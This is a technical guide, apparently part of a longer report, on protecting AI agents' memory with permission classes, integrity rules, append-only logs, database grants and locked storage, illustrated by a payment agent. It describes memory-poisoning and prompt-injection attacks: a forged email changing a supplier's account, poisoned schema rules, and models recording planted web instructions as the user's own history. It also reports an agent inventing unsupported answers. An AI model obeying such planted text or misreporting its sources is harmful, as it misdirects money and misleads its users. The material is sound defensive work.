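Notes can also contain rules that were never true. In one run, Zhang and colleagues included failed attempts in the records, expecting GPT-5.4 to use them to weed out bad notes. Instead, the model turned a recurring fragment of the failed programs into a rule for a type of puzzle that did not exist. Two of its five final notes described this rule.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how such a rule can perpetuate itself in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, and they call this error reproduction. The agent stores a faulty rule and follows it in a later task, and the harness records the agent's actions. When the model next looks for lessons in the records, it finds actions that fit the rule and may derive the same rule again.

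An append-only log can show that an agent did something without showing that it had good reason to. Suppose the payment agent wrongly infers a rule that S wants every invoice paid in two instalments. It pays the next three invoices this way, and S accepts the money. The log now contains three accurate records of instalment payments, which look like evidence for the rule. Deleting the rule would leave those records in place.

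As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a design that stores only tasks, actions and outcomes. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few similar records and either uses them directly or has a model write guidance based on them. It discards the guidance when the task is finished. They compared this design with three others over ten rounds of learning, on three benchmarks with three models. The average success rates were:

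| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

An agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged about 41%, so stored lessons helped, but less than the records they came from. Adding the lessons to the records lowered the average. In a separate test, the researchers stored the guidance instead of discarding it. The success rate fell in all four settings. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%.

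These results show that storing lessons can hurt performance, but not that errors lead to more errors. To look for this effect, Wang and colleagues flagged each lesson whose use was associated with a success rate at least five percentage points lower. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from work that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. The researchers present this only as an association, and difficult tasks could produce the same pattern because an agent fails at them more often whichever lesson it uses. Their own design doesn't fully eliminate the feedback loop, because temporary guidance still influences the actions that go into the records.

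### Wrong details in a nightly rewrite

Mistakes in the records would do less harm if a model could recognize them while condensing. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens, and rewrote its memory every night from that day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages, using plausible wrong details in some runs, such as "cherries" in place of "peaches", and text from *Moby-Dick* in others.

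After the tenth night, the agent answered 76% of the questions correctly, both with clean transcripts and with *Moby-Dick* text in 40% of the messages. Zou examined the agent's memory from one *Moby-Dick* run and found 112 notes marking content as corrupted and nothing from the novel. When 40% of the messages instead contained plausible wrong details, the score fell to 60%, and the memory Zou examined from that condition had only one note marking content as corrupted.

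The agent often answered wrongly even when a correct copy remained elsewhere. When some of the relevant messages were wrong but at least one was still right, it answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% when the transcripts were clean. This may be partly because the model was instructed, during the rewrite, to keep the newer version when something had changed. An email announcing a supplier's new bank account would look like such a change.

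Zou's results are also evidence that rewriting doesn't always degrade a memory. With clean transcripts, recall showed no downward trend for facts up to ten nights old. But the agent rewrote its memory only ten times, while Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of updates. Any item the agent didn't mention in a rewrite also stayed unchanged, and the agent was remembering facts, which may survive condensing better than general lessons do. Zou tested one model on three conversation histories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

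### The cost of keeping every record

Raw records accumulate for as long as the agent runs, and Zhang and colleagues concede that keeping them all can't be the long-term answer. In Zou's experiment, an agent answered 76% of the questions when it rewrote its memory, but only 14% when it kept just the most recent messages, up to the same size limit. This isn't evidence against keeping every record, because the agent had thrown the older messages away. An append-only log would keep them on disk, where the agent could search them. Storage is a minor problem, since a year of plain text at 130,000 tokens a day takes up roughly 200 megabytes.

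The tighter limit is how much the model can usefully read at once, and a few well-chosen records often suffice. Wang and colleagues found that their agent did better when it retrieved five records than when it retrieved one or ten, on both benchmarks they tried. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini records of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model succeeded in 91% of new tasks with all the records and 77% with only 16 of them. With lessons distilled by three different methods, it succeeded in between 57% and 75%. A model had already summarized each record separately, so the result is better evidence against repeatedly merging and rewriting notes than against summarizing a record once.

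*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compares how accurately a model answers questions about long conversations when given verbatim passages or model-written notes. With the same search method and the same answering model, accuracy was 43.9% with passages and 28.0% with notes. The passages gave the model nearly twice as much text, which may account for part of the difference.

Searching the log has limits too. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* points out that a search for similar text can miss a fact that is in the store, because it doesn't check whether a condition holds. To list all the invoices over €10,000 that the company disputed last year, for example, an agent would need to go through every record or consult an index. The agent therefore still needs derived notes and indexes, which can be checked against the log. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes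 estimating drift by measuring how far the current notes have moved from an unchangeable record of the original observations.

A complete log has another drawback that grows with its length. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that original records may contain passwords, personal information and proprietary code. They may also contain conclusions that later turned out to be false. A company that keeps every record therefore has to restrict who can read the log and which parts the agent can read.

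## Deciding what the agent may read, append to and rewrite

Different parts of an agent's state need different permissions, which a developer can work out before choosing a storage system. The developer first lists every piece of text that can reach the model's input. For each item, the developer asks who is the authority on it, what harm a wrong value would do and whether the task requires the agent to change it, then uses the answers to assign the item to one of four classes.

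### Listing what the model reads

Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, shows roughly what such a list contains. The harness supplies the conversation history, fixed instructions and short notes that the agent edits. The model searches larger collections when it needs them, and it sees only the names and descriptions of stored procedures until it loads one.

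A developer can't tell from a label such as "knowledge base" who can change the content. In Cloudflare's toolkit, adding a searchable knowledge base also gives the agent a tool for writing entries to it. In Anthropic's managed system, agents can write to a memory store unless the developer sets it to read-only.

The list should also cover short pieces of text that people may not think of as memory. When a developer attaches a memory store, Anthropic's harness copies the store's name and description into the system prompt. An index shows the model document titles, which an outsider may have chosen.

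### Three questions and four classes

The authority on a piece of information is the person or system whose version counts when versions differ. For example, the finance staff are the authority on which account belongs to a supplier, and the payment system is the authority on whether a payment went through. The agent is the authority only on things like its own plan for the current task.

The harm a wrong value can do is separate from the harm a leak can do. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, proposed grading data by the harm that sabotage could do, whether or not the data was secret. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes, which many programs may read but where a false entry could disrupt military logistics in an emergency. Similarly, many employees may look up account numbers in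 a supplier register, but one false entry can send money to a thief.

An agent often doesn't need to rewrite the information it reads. The payment agent needs to know suppliers' account numbers, but it can pay invoices for years without editing one.

The four classes are:

- **Read-only:** material whose authority is outside the agent and which the agent has no need to change.
- **Append-only:** the record of what happened, such as messages, tool calls and results. The agent needs to add to it but never to alter an old entry.
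- **Rewritable derived memory:** summaries, lessons and indexes, which the agent may change freely.
- **Temporary workspace:** plans, calculations and drafts, which the harness deletes when the task ends.

A note belongs in derived memory only if its sources are kept. Cloudflare's toolkit mostly meets this condition when it condenses a long conversation. It stores the summary in a separate table and shows it to the model in place of the older messages, which stay in the database. But when a tool's output is too large for a database row, the toolkit keeps only a preview. Nobody can then check the agent's conclusions against the full output unless the tool returns the same result again.

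Anthropic's consolidation feature writes the condensed notes to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic's documentation suggests archiving or deleting the original once the agent has switched to the new store. Archiving is the better choice if no log contains the sources of the condensed notes.

### Permissions for the payment agent

For the agent that pays suppliers, the answers might look like this:

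| State | Authority | Cost of a wrong value | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Head of finance | Errors in every task | Read-only |
| Stored procedures | Finance staff | The same error each time the agent uses one | Read-only |
| Supplier register | Finance staff | Money goes to the wrong account | Read-only |
| Payment status | Payment system | Missed or double payments | Read-only |
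| Log of messages, tool calls and results | The harness, as recorder | Misleading summaries and audits | Append-only |
| Summaries, lessons and indexes | The log and the register | Bad drafts until someone rebuilds them | Rewritable derived memory |
| Plan and payment drafts | The agent | Usually one failed task | Temporary workspace |

Some agents write their own procedures, but this one can only propose them. As Dash and colleagues argue, an attacker can do the most harm through procedures.

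The harness should copy incoming messages and tool results into the log word for word, and give the agent a separate way to add remarks. If the agent wrote all the entries, the log might contain only the agent's misleading version of an email.

The authority column also helps in designing the payment tool. The agent can give the tool a supplier's name and an amount, and the tool can look up the account number in the register. Then a false account number in the agent's summary can't misdirect the money, though the agent could still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount.

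The storage system has to enforce these permissions, and the agent must not be able to change the settings that hold them.

### Biba's integrity rules

The MITRE report contains a formal version of this reasoning. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which expresses how far others can rely on it. Write il(s) for the level of a program s and il(o) for the level of a data object o. Under what the report calls the strict integrity policy, two rules govern access to data:

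- **Reading:** s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- **Writing:** s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Under these integrity rules, a program can't read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. Suppose the supplier register has integrity level 2, the agent level 1 and an outside email level 0. The agent can read the register but can't change it, so the register is a read-only reference store. The agent can't read the email, because its level is lower than the agent's.

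The two rules also block indirect routes. If a program s reads o₁ and writes to o₂, then il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same holds for the next program that copies from o₂ to o₃, so information can never reach a higher level than it started at. A false account number in an email could not reach the register, however many summaries it passed through.

An agent that reads back its own log breaks the reading rule. The log includes the email about S's new account, so the log as a whole can't rank above level 0, and the agent may append to it but not read it. Relabelling the log as level 1 doesn't help, because whatever copied the email into it would then have moved level 0 text to a higher level. Following the rules strictly isn't practical, because the agent would have no memory of past sessions and couldn't even read an invoice.

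The report's low-water mark policy permits such reads but lowers the reader's level. After s reads o, its new level is

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Once the agent reads the email, it drops to level 0 and can't change anything above that level. Another rule allows a program to call only programs at its own level or below, so the agent also can't call a payment tool at level 1. Biba conceded that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program's level can only fall, so a program can lock itself out of files it needs until someone restarts it. Restarting an agent is easy, but its level falls again as soon as the harness loads a summary of the email.

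Biba also described a ring policy, which drops the reading rule, so programs may read anything but must check it themselves. An agent with a read-only register and free access to its log works this way. However, Biba expected someone to verify that each program checked its input properly, and there is no known way to verify this for a language model.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-water mark to stored text instead of to the agent. A summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs. The model counts as an input of the lowest authority, so anything it writes remains untrusted until the owner approves it. The agent can keep working after it reads a forged invoice, but the harness rejects a payment to an account taken from that invoice unless the owner approves. The researchers have not yet implemented the design.

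Biba had considered lowering the level of data in a similar way and thought it unsuitable, because careless programs would eventually reduce every object to the lowest level. This could easily happen to a notes file that an agent rewrites in place. It is less of a problem for an append-only log if every entry has its own label, since later writes don't change earlier entries.

### Karpathy's LLM wiki

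Andrej Karpathy's *LLM Wiki* (2026) proposes a knowledge base that a language model maintains for its user, with a similar division of permissions. The user collects source documents, which are read-only for the model. The model turns them into linked pages, which are derived memory that it keeps revising, and records each operation in an append-only log. A schema file describes how the model should organize everything. The schema doesn't fit this division because Karpathy has the user and the model develop it together.

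*Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) classes the schema as procedural memory because it contains the rules for merging, correcting and retiring pages. This makes it the most dangerous file for the model to edit. If a poisoned article led the model to add a rule such as "treat this publisher as authoritative", the rule would affect every page written afterwards. Making the schema read-only and having the model propose changes would be safer. The user already helps revise the schema, so approving each change would add little work.

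The pages are exposed to the gradual damage that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the model may revise 10 to 15 of them for a single new source. Karpathy also recommends saving good answers as new pages, so the model's answers can become evidence for later ones.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes how unsupported answers got into the records of a research team that maintained a wiki with agents. When an agent couldn't read the evidence on a web page, it filled in answers from its training data. The team noticed because one answer cited "prior knowledge" as its source. The wiki had kept the detailed answers from earlier experiments, so the team could check those too without rerunning the experiments, and the team corrected several inflated claims.

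Commenters on Karpathy's proposal had the same worry. One asked how to prevent invented details from becoming accepted truth after many updates. Another described a script that blocks new revisions while any page has a serious contradiction marked as unresolved. The script takes little compute, but it relies on the model to notice and mark the contradiction.

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) presents a research system, also called LLM-Wiki, in which a model checks pages against their sources for unsupported facts. The system also turns recurring errors into rules and adds them to the prompts for future pages. This may improve the pages, but the system is then writing some of its own instructions, which need the same protection as a schema.

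Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a ready-made version for the company's Hermes agent, calls its source files immutable and forbids the agent to modify them. Yet the agent saves these files itself and updates a file if the original web page has changed. Each file includes a hash, a short value computed from the content, which should reveal any later edit. But an agent that altered the text could also replace the hash, because both are in the same file. The log is also only loosely append-only. After 500 entries the agent renames it and starts a new one, and an agent with permission to do that could also replace the log.

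At the start of each session, Hermes reads the schema, the index and the last 20 to 30 log entries. The log entry for a new source includes the source's title, so an attacker could make the model read a sentence at the start of several sessions by using it as the title of an article.

### Stores that several agents share

Suppose the company adds a second agent, which answers suppliers' emails. It reads far more outside text than the payment agent, so the payment agent shouldn't see the email agent's notes by default. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory into namespaces, which are separate areas with their own paths, for each user, session, agent or team. The storage service checks which paths an agent may use and rejects requests for any others, even if the model makes up a path by mistake. AWS still allows deliberate, authorized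 sharing, such as a store of product knowledge that all support agents read.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes entries visible to one agent, to a team, to a customer's whole account, or only under an explicit policy. The researchers tested these limits on their own memory service, MemClaw. It kept customers' data separate, but an agent could read entries meant for the same customer's other agents by requesting them by identifier. The operator fixed this during the study. A developer should therefore test every way of reading an entry, because a limit that works for one type of request may be missing from another.

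If two agents with write access read the same note and each saves a revised version, the second save erases the first agent's change. To prevent this, Anthropic lets an update include a hash of the version the agent read, and the store rejects the update if the note has changed since then. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) identifies five kinds of error that can occur when several agents work on shared state at once.

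A simpler arrangement is to give each path only one writer. *LogAct* (2026) suggests dividing a database among agents so that each owns a range of entries, or letting a single agent handle all access. In *L3M* (2026), only one component can add to an agent's log. It takes user messages, model replies and tool results from its queue and records those consistent with the log so far.

In the example, the email agent and the payment agent would each have a folder that no one else can write to. The finance staff would maintain a supplier folder that both agents can read. This prevents the agents from overwriting each other's notes and shows who wrote each one. The notes could still be false, so the payment agent still needs a good reason to read the email agent's folder.

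### Keeping the reference store up to date

Read-only material becomes outdated if the people responsible for it don't update it. If S really changes banks, the agent will keep paying into the old account until someone edits the register, even though the email announcing the change is in its log.

An agent may also work from old text after the original has changed because it is using a copy. Cloudflare's toolkit, for example, assembles the system prompt once and reuses it until the developer asks for a new one, because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Old text may be acceptable for general instructions, but a payment tool should look up the account number at the moment of payment.

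A memory system can also reject a correction. Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw sometimes rejected an entry that contradicted an older one, because it checked for near-duplicates before contradictions. Such a filter could treat two entries about S's bank account as duplicates if they differ only in the number.

The agent can help keep the register current by proposing changes for someone else to make. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) formalizes this division as two separate functions. One selects an agent and obtains its proposed action. The other decides what happens to the proposal and updates the audit log and the review queue. For the payment agent, the route could work like this:

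1. The agent appends a proposal to the log. It gives the current value in the register, the new value and the log entries that support the change.
2. A program checks that the proposal is complete and that the register still contains the value the agent gave as current.
3. A member of the finance staff reads the original email, not just the agent's summary, and calls the supplier on the phone number in the register.
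4. If the supplier confirms the change, the staff member edits the register with credentials that the agent doesn't have.
5. The harness records the decision in the log, so that the agent can see it and doesn't submit the same proposal again.

The phone call matters because an attacker who controls the email may also have supplied the phone number in it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies the same principle to memory entries. At least two independent parties must support an entry before it gains authority, and they must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate organizational domains. Louck traces this requirement to the separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson model, an older set of rules for protecting data.

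A long queue of proposals is a security risk, because a reviewer with fifty to get through may start approving them unread. It isn't clear how much reviewing to expect. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues plan to measure how often their design would need the owner's approval, but they have no results yet.

The company can shorten the queue by reserving human review for changes that could do serious harm. A change of bank account needs a phone call, but a program could check a corrected postcode against a public directory and accept it automatically. A change to a supplier's phone number also needs human review, even though it may look harmless, because the finance staff rely on that number to verify changes of account. An attacker who could change the number without review could then change the bank account and answer the verification call.

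## Enforcing the permissions in files, databases and cloud storage

Something outside the model has to enforce the permissions a developer chooses for each part of the agent's state. A limit is enforced only if it holds no matter what the model outputs, including a command that an attacker's email led the model to write.

### Why an instruction is not enough

The model may disobey an instruction such as "never change the supplier register". Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which documents Claude Code's instruction files, warns that Claude follows long files less consistently and may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. It recommends using instruction files for matters such as coding style, and using Claude Code's settings to block particular tools, commands or file paths. Claude Code applies those settings whatever the model decides.

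In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) measured how often models refuse attacks on their own. Each of 15 models had access to dangerous tools and faced eight attack scenarios, each run five times. A model passed a scenario only if it never made the dangerous call. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, pass rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed only half of the scenarios.

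Kodathala then added a gateway, a program on a separate machine that approves or rejects each tool call. No attack succeeded with any model. The gateway's rules guaranteed this, because they reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the test treated every caller as someone else. But the result also didn't depend on which model the agent used, which is the reason for moving the decision out of the model.

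A second test, in a simulated bank, is closer to the payment example. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees and blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. When Kodathala instead marked untrusted text in the prompt, one model made the payment the attacker wanted in 2 of 20 cases, although it had made none without a defence. The increase may be due to chance, but the marking didn't prevent those two payments.

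The harness or another program carries out the model's requests using an account and credentials. The model can do only what that account's permissions allow.

### Separate operating-system accounts

On Linux, every program runs under a user account, and every file has an owner and permissions that determine who may read or write it. If the supplier register were a file, the finance system's account could own it, and the account the agent's tools run under could have permission only to read it. The operating system would then reject any command from the model to change the register.

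This works only if the harness runs the agent's commands under a different account from its own. Otherwise, if the harness can write to the log, the model can too.

Ordinary Linux permissions have two gaps. The right to delete or rename a file depends on the permissions of its directory, so an account that can write to the directory may be able to replace a file it can't edit. Ordinary permissions also don't include an append-only option, so an account that can add to a log file can also overwrite it.

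The file's owner and the system administrator can change the permissions at any time. Log rotation, which means closing a large or old log file and starting a new one, is easy because a job running under the log's own account can do it. A backup program needs only read access, but whoever restores the files must also restore their owners and permissions. Every developer should start with separate accounts because they take almost no effort to set up and the other mechanisms depend on them.

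### Read-only mounts

Agents often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. Mounting a folder makes it appear in that view, and the operator can make the mount read-only. The system then rejects every write through the mount, even if the files' own permissions would allow it.

Anthropic uses this mechanism for the read-only memory stores in its managed agents. Developers set a store's access when they create a session, and they can't attach or remove stores while the session is running. If a company runs the sandbox on its own servers, the store's folder is a copy that a worker program downloads and keeps in sync, so developers should test separately whether writes fail there.

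Anyone who controls the sandbox's configuration can lift the restriction, and so can a program inside the sandbox with permission to change mounts. The original folder also remains writable through other routes, which its maintainers need, and backups can still read it.

A read-only mount suits instructions, procedures and reference documents. It also works well for closed logs, but not for a log in use, because the agent can't append to it. Anthropic suggests a similar approach for memory stores, in which the developer attaches a large old store as read-only and adds a new one for writing.

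These memory stores are a poor place for the log because each holds at most 10,000 documents. An agent that wrote 5,000 entries a day, each as its own document, would fill a store in two days.

### The Linux append-only attribute

Administrators can also make a Linux file append-only by using the chattr command to set an attribute that is separate from the file's ordinary permissions. Programs can then open the file for writing only in append mode, according to the manual page *chattr(1)* (2025). Linux also prevents them from shortening, deleting or renaming the file. A related attribute, immutable, blocks additions as well, so it suits closed logs.

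Ubuntu's manual adds that the append-only restriction applies even to the superuser, the administrator account that can normally do anything. But the superuser, or any program with the CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE privilege, can remove the attribute and then edit the file. The attribute therefore does little to protect the memory of an agent that runs as superuser.

Neither attribute affects a program that already has the file open for writing, and not every file system supports them.

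Rotation needs some care because it usually involves renaming the log, which the attribute forbids. One solution is to give each day its own file:

1. A privileged job creates the next day's file and makes it append-only before the logging program opens it.
2. At midnight, the logging program closes the old file and opens the new one.
3. The job makes the old file immutable.

The job never has to remove an attribute, but because it has the privilege to, it should run under an account that the agent's tools can't use.

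Common copying tools don't preserve these attributes, so a restored log is an ordinary file until an administrator sets them again. The append-only attribute is a good choice for a single agent that runs on one Linux machine and keeps its log as a text file.

### A logging service that accepts only additions

If several agents or machines write to the same log, a small logging service can handle all the entries. It runs on its own machine and allows only adding entries and perhaps reading them. A program that has no other way to reach the log therefore can't change or delete entries. The service can also number and date each entry and identify the sender from its credentials, so the agent can't choose these details.

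Kodathala's gateway resembles such a service, but it records decisions about tool calls rather than an agent's notes. It keeps its rules and log on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Excluding network time, it decides on a call in at most 0.03 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call of a second or more.

The gateway also limits how often an agent can use a tool and how much it can write at once. A logging service needs similar limits, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise fill the disk with valid entries.

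Administrators of the service's machine can still change the log, and detecting such changes requires other techniques. The service can rotate its files and make backups without any change to the agents, but it is one more program to maintain, and the developer has to decide what happens when it fails. For an agent that handles money, the harness should hold back payments until the service is working again.

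### Database grants

Databases have separate rights for adding and changing data. The *Privileges* section of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, lists separate privileges for reading a table (SELECT), adding rows (INSERT, abbreviated "a" for "append"), changing them (UPDATE), deleting them (DELETE) and emptying the whole table (TRUNCATE).

Suppose the company keeps its log in a table where the database fills in the number, time and writer of each entry by default. The harness has one account and the agent's tools have another. The owner of the tables could set the permissions like this:

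```
REVOKE ALL ON agent_log, supplier_register FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT (content) ON agent_log TO harness, agent;
GRANT SELECT ON supplier_register TO agent;
```

The first line removes any rights granted to PUBLIC, PostgreSQL's name for every account. The second lets the harness and the agent read the log and set only the content column of new entries. If the writer column defaults to the account's name, the agent can't pass off its own remark as a record from the harness. It also can't backdate an entry. The third line makes the supplier register read-only for the agent.

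If the entry numbers come from a separate counter, called a sequence, both accounts also need permission to use it. The USAGE privilege is enough, so they don't need UPDATE, which would also let them reset the counter.

An account may have more rights than these lines suggest. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *GRANT*, an account has its own privileges plus those of PUBLIC and of the groups it belongs to. Removing a right for one column also has no effect if the account has the same right for the whole table. A reviewer can list a table's privileges with \dp and look up the account's groups separately. Neither account should have UPDATE (shown as w), DELETE (d) or TRUNCATE (D) on the log, directly or through a group.

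Newer versions of PostgreSQL have more privileges to check. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the manual for version 17, lists MAINTAIN, which lets an account lock a table. Neither account needs it, and a lock held by one could keep the other from adding entries.

The table's owner can always delete or redefine it, and a superuser can bypass the grants, so no running part of the agent should use either account. The owner can rotate the table by dividing it by month and moving old months to an archive, while the harness and the agent keep using the same table name. A backup account needs only read access. The standard backup of a single database includes the grants but not the accounts they refer to, so the operator has to back up the accounts separately.

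Database grants are a good choice for a company that already runs a database, or for an agent that searches its log by date, supplier or amount.

### Object storage with retention locks

Some cloud providers let customers lock a stored file, which they call an object, for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for the company's S3 storage service. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the lock or delete the object early. In compliance mode, nobody can do either, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the whole AWS account. The only way to delete the object early is to delete the account.

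S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of an object. Someone with write access can still upload a new version under the same name, and a program that requests the object by name then gets the new version. A request to delete the object by name also appears to succeed, but S3 only adds a marker that hides the object and keeps the locked version. Auditors should therefore record the version identifier of each log file and use it to retrieve the file.

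Two details can weaken the protection. In governance mode, AWS's web console requests a bypass of the lock by default, so an administrator with the special permission can delete a locked object without an extra step. A retention period in an upload request also overrides the default for the bucket (the container that holds the objects), so an uploader with permission to set retention could choose a very short period.

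To prevent this, the bucket's policy can set minimum and maximum retention periods. The maximum is useful too, because nobody can shorten a 50-year period set by mistake in compliance mode.

AWS also offers legal holds, which have no end date and are useful during an audit or investigation. Any user with the relevant permission can remove one.

Object locks suit finished files better than a log that grows entry by entry, so the logging service could upload each hour's entries as a new locked object. These objects also serve as a backup. In compliance mode, even an attacker with an administrator's password can't erase them unless they can delete the whole account. The current hour's entries don't have this protection until they are uploaded.

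If a password or someone's personal details get into a log file locked in compliance mode, the company can't delete them until the lock expires. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first. Compliance mode is best for records that regulators or outside auditors will rely on, once the company has decided what those records may contain.

For the payment agent, the company could keep instructions and procedures in a read-only mount, the register and log in PostgreSQL, and hourly copies of the log in locked object storage. Each adds accounts and settings that somebody can misconfigure.

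### Configuration errors to look for

A reviewer should follow every route by which the agent can reach a protected item, including routes the developer didn't intend it to use. These are the main errors to look for:

- **The agent's account owns the protected directory or table.** An owner can restore its own write access. The reviewer should check who owns each item and who can write to the directories above it.
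- **A tool server has wider rights than the agent.** A tool server is a separate program that carries out tool calls, often with its own credentials. The reviewer should check which account it uses and what that account can do.
- **Administrator credentials are in the agent's environment.** They may be in a settings file, an environment variable or a cloud role that the machine can use. Kodathala's gateway keeps all credentials on its own machine and adds them to a call only after approving it.
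- **The search index is writable while its source is locked.** The model reads what the search returns, so false text in the index can mislead it as easily as a false entry in the log. Only the program that builds the index should be able to write to it.
- **Built-in tools bypass the controls.** Kodathala tested two agent systems with their own shell, file and web tools still enabled. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. The reviewer should check which tools are enabled, and the operator can also put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.
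- **A default setting allows too much.** As well as stores that are writable by default, AWS warns about agents that share memory by default. The reviewer should look at the setting in effect, since the configuration file may not mention it.
- **Background jobs skip the checks.** AWS warns that companies sometimes check only what arrives from outside and let consolidation jobs, tool outputs and messages between agents write to memory unchecked. A consolidation job should be able to read the log but write only to derived memory.
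- **The agent can edit its own permissions.** The reviewer should check who can write to the harness's settings, the sandbox configuration and the scripts that start the agent.

AWS also warns against setting an agent's permissions when it is first deployed and never reviewing them. A new tool or a change of account is a good reason to repeat the review. For the time between reviews, AWS recommends alarms that go off when an agent makes an unusual number of writes or tries to read memory outside its own area.

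### An acceptance test

Permissions from different places can combine in unexpected ways, so besides reading the settings, the developer should attempt the forbidden operations on a test copy of the system. The test accounts should have the same rights as the real ones, and the developer should try each operation through every tool the agent could use to attempt it.

This table lists tests for the payment agent. The uploader is the account that copies the log to locked object storage.

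| Account | Attempted operation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read supplier S's account number in the register | Success |
| Agent | Change the account number | Refusal |
| Agent | Edit, delete or rename an instruction file | Refusal |
| Agent | Add a remark to the log | Success, with the number, time and writer set by the database |
| Agent | Add a remark with a chosen date or writer | Refusal |
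| Agent and harness | Change or delete an entry | Refusal |
| Agent and harness | Empty, redefine or delete the log table | Refusal |
| Agent | Grant itself the right to change entries | No new right, though PostgreSQL may give only a warning |
| Agent | Write to the search index | Refusal |
| Agent | Upload to or delete from the locked storage | Refusal |
| Uploader | Delete a locked version by its identifier | Error 403, access denied |
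| Uploader | Delete a locked object by name alone | Refusal, or code 200 if the account may delete; the locked version remains |
| Uploader | Upload a different file under the same name | Success, with the locked version unchanged |
| Uploader | Shorten a lock in compliance mode | Refusal |
| Harness | Add entries during log rotation | Each entry appears exactly once |
| Agent | Request a payment while logging is down | No payment until logging works again |
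| Operator | Restore a backup and repeat the tests | The same results |

If the log is a Linux file, the developer should try to overwrite, shorten, delete and rename it, and to remove its append-only attribute. Every attempt should fail.

After each test, the developer should check the stored data as well as the system's reply. S3 can report a successful deletion even though the locked version is still there. PostgreSQL can respond to a grant attempt with a warning instead of an error, because an account with some rights on a table may run the command but can pass on only the rights it is allowed to grant.

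Testing the operations that should succeed is important too, because a system that refused everything would pass most of the other tests but leave the agent unable to do its work.

### How much storage the log needs

Suppose the agent adds 5,000 entries a day and each takes up 2 KB:

5,000 × 2 KB = 10 MB a day

10 MB × 365 = 3.65 GB a year

Three copies of seven years' entries would take about 77 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, one copy of a year's log would cost about 11 cents a month to store.

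The search index and stored files may take up more space than the log itself. Many search indexes represent each entry as a list of numbers. With 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes each, the index needs about 6 KB per entry, three times as much as the text. If the company also keeps 200 invoices a day as 500 KB files, they add 100 MB a day, ten times as much as the log adds.

A poorly designed upload job can increase the cost much further. Suppose the job uploads the entire log every day under the same name, and every version stays locked for at least a year. The first version is 10 MB, the second 20 MB, and so on. After a year, the total is

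10 MB × (1 + 2 + … + 365) ≈ 668 GB

If the job uploaded only the new entries each day, the total would be 3.65 GB. In compliance mode, the company couldn't delete the unnecessary copies and would have to pay for them until their locks expired.

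## Deciding which log entries the agent may act on

An append-only log preserves planted false claims along with true records. In the payment example, it keeps the email about supplier S's new bank account (entry 5) word for word, and the agent could find the claim whenever it searches for S. File permissions don't determine whether the agent is allowed to send money to an account number it finds in the log.

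Filters that read the text can't reliably decide which entries the agent may act on, as the detector tests showed. Sharma argues formally that an attacker who can write any fluent text can always produce a false entry that a fixed content filter accepts, at least if the filter accepts anything on the subject. It is therefore safer to decide based on where an entry came from, so the log has to record each entry's source.

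### What to record about each entry

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, treats a memory as something with an origin, transformations, revisions, conditions of validity and later effects. For the payment agent, the fields could look like this:

| Field | Entry 5, the email | Entry 6, the agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Incoming email | The agent's own note |
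| Sender | Unverified address | The payment agent |
| Time | Server clock | Server clock |
| Source entries | None | Entries 1 to 5 |
| Transformation | Exact copy | Model-written summary |
| Scope | Supplier S | Supplier S |
| Expiry | 30 days | 30 days |
| Authority | None | None, inherited from entry 5 |

Each new entry lists the entries it draws on, because nobody can add later effects to these fields in an old entry.

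The harness has to fill in these fields, because the model may record a source incorrectly. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models by having them condense untrusted text into memories. On tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs, between 95.8% and 100% of the malicious memories presented outside text as something with more authority, such as the user's own history. In one example, a web page contained an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors, and the model recorded this as the user's workflow.

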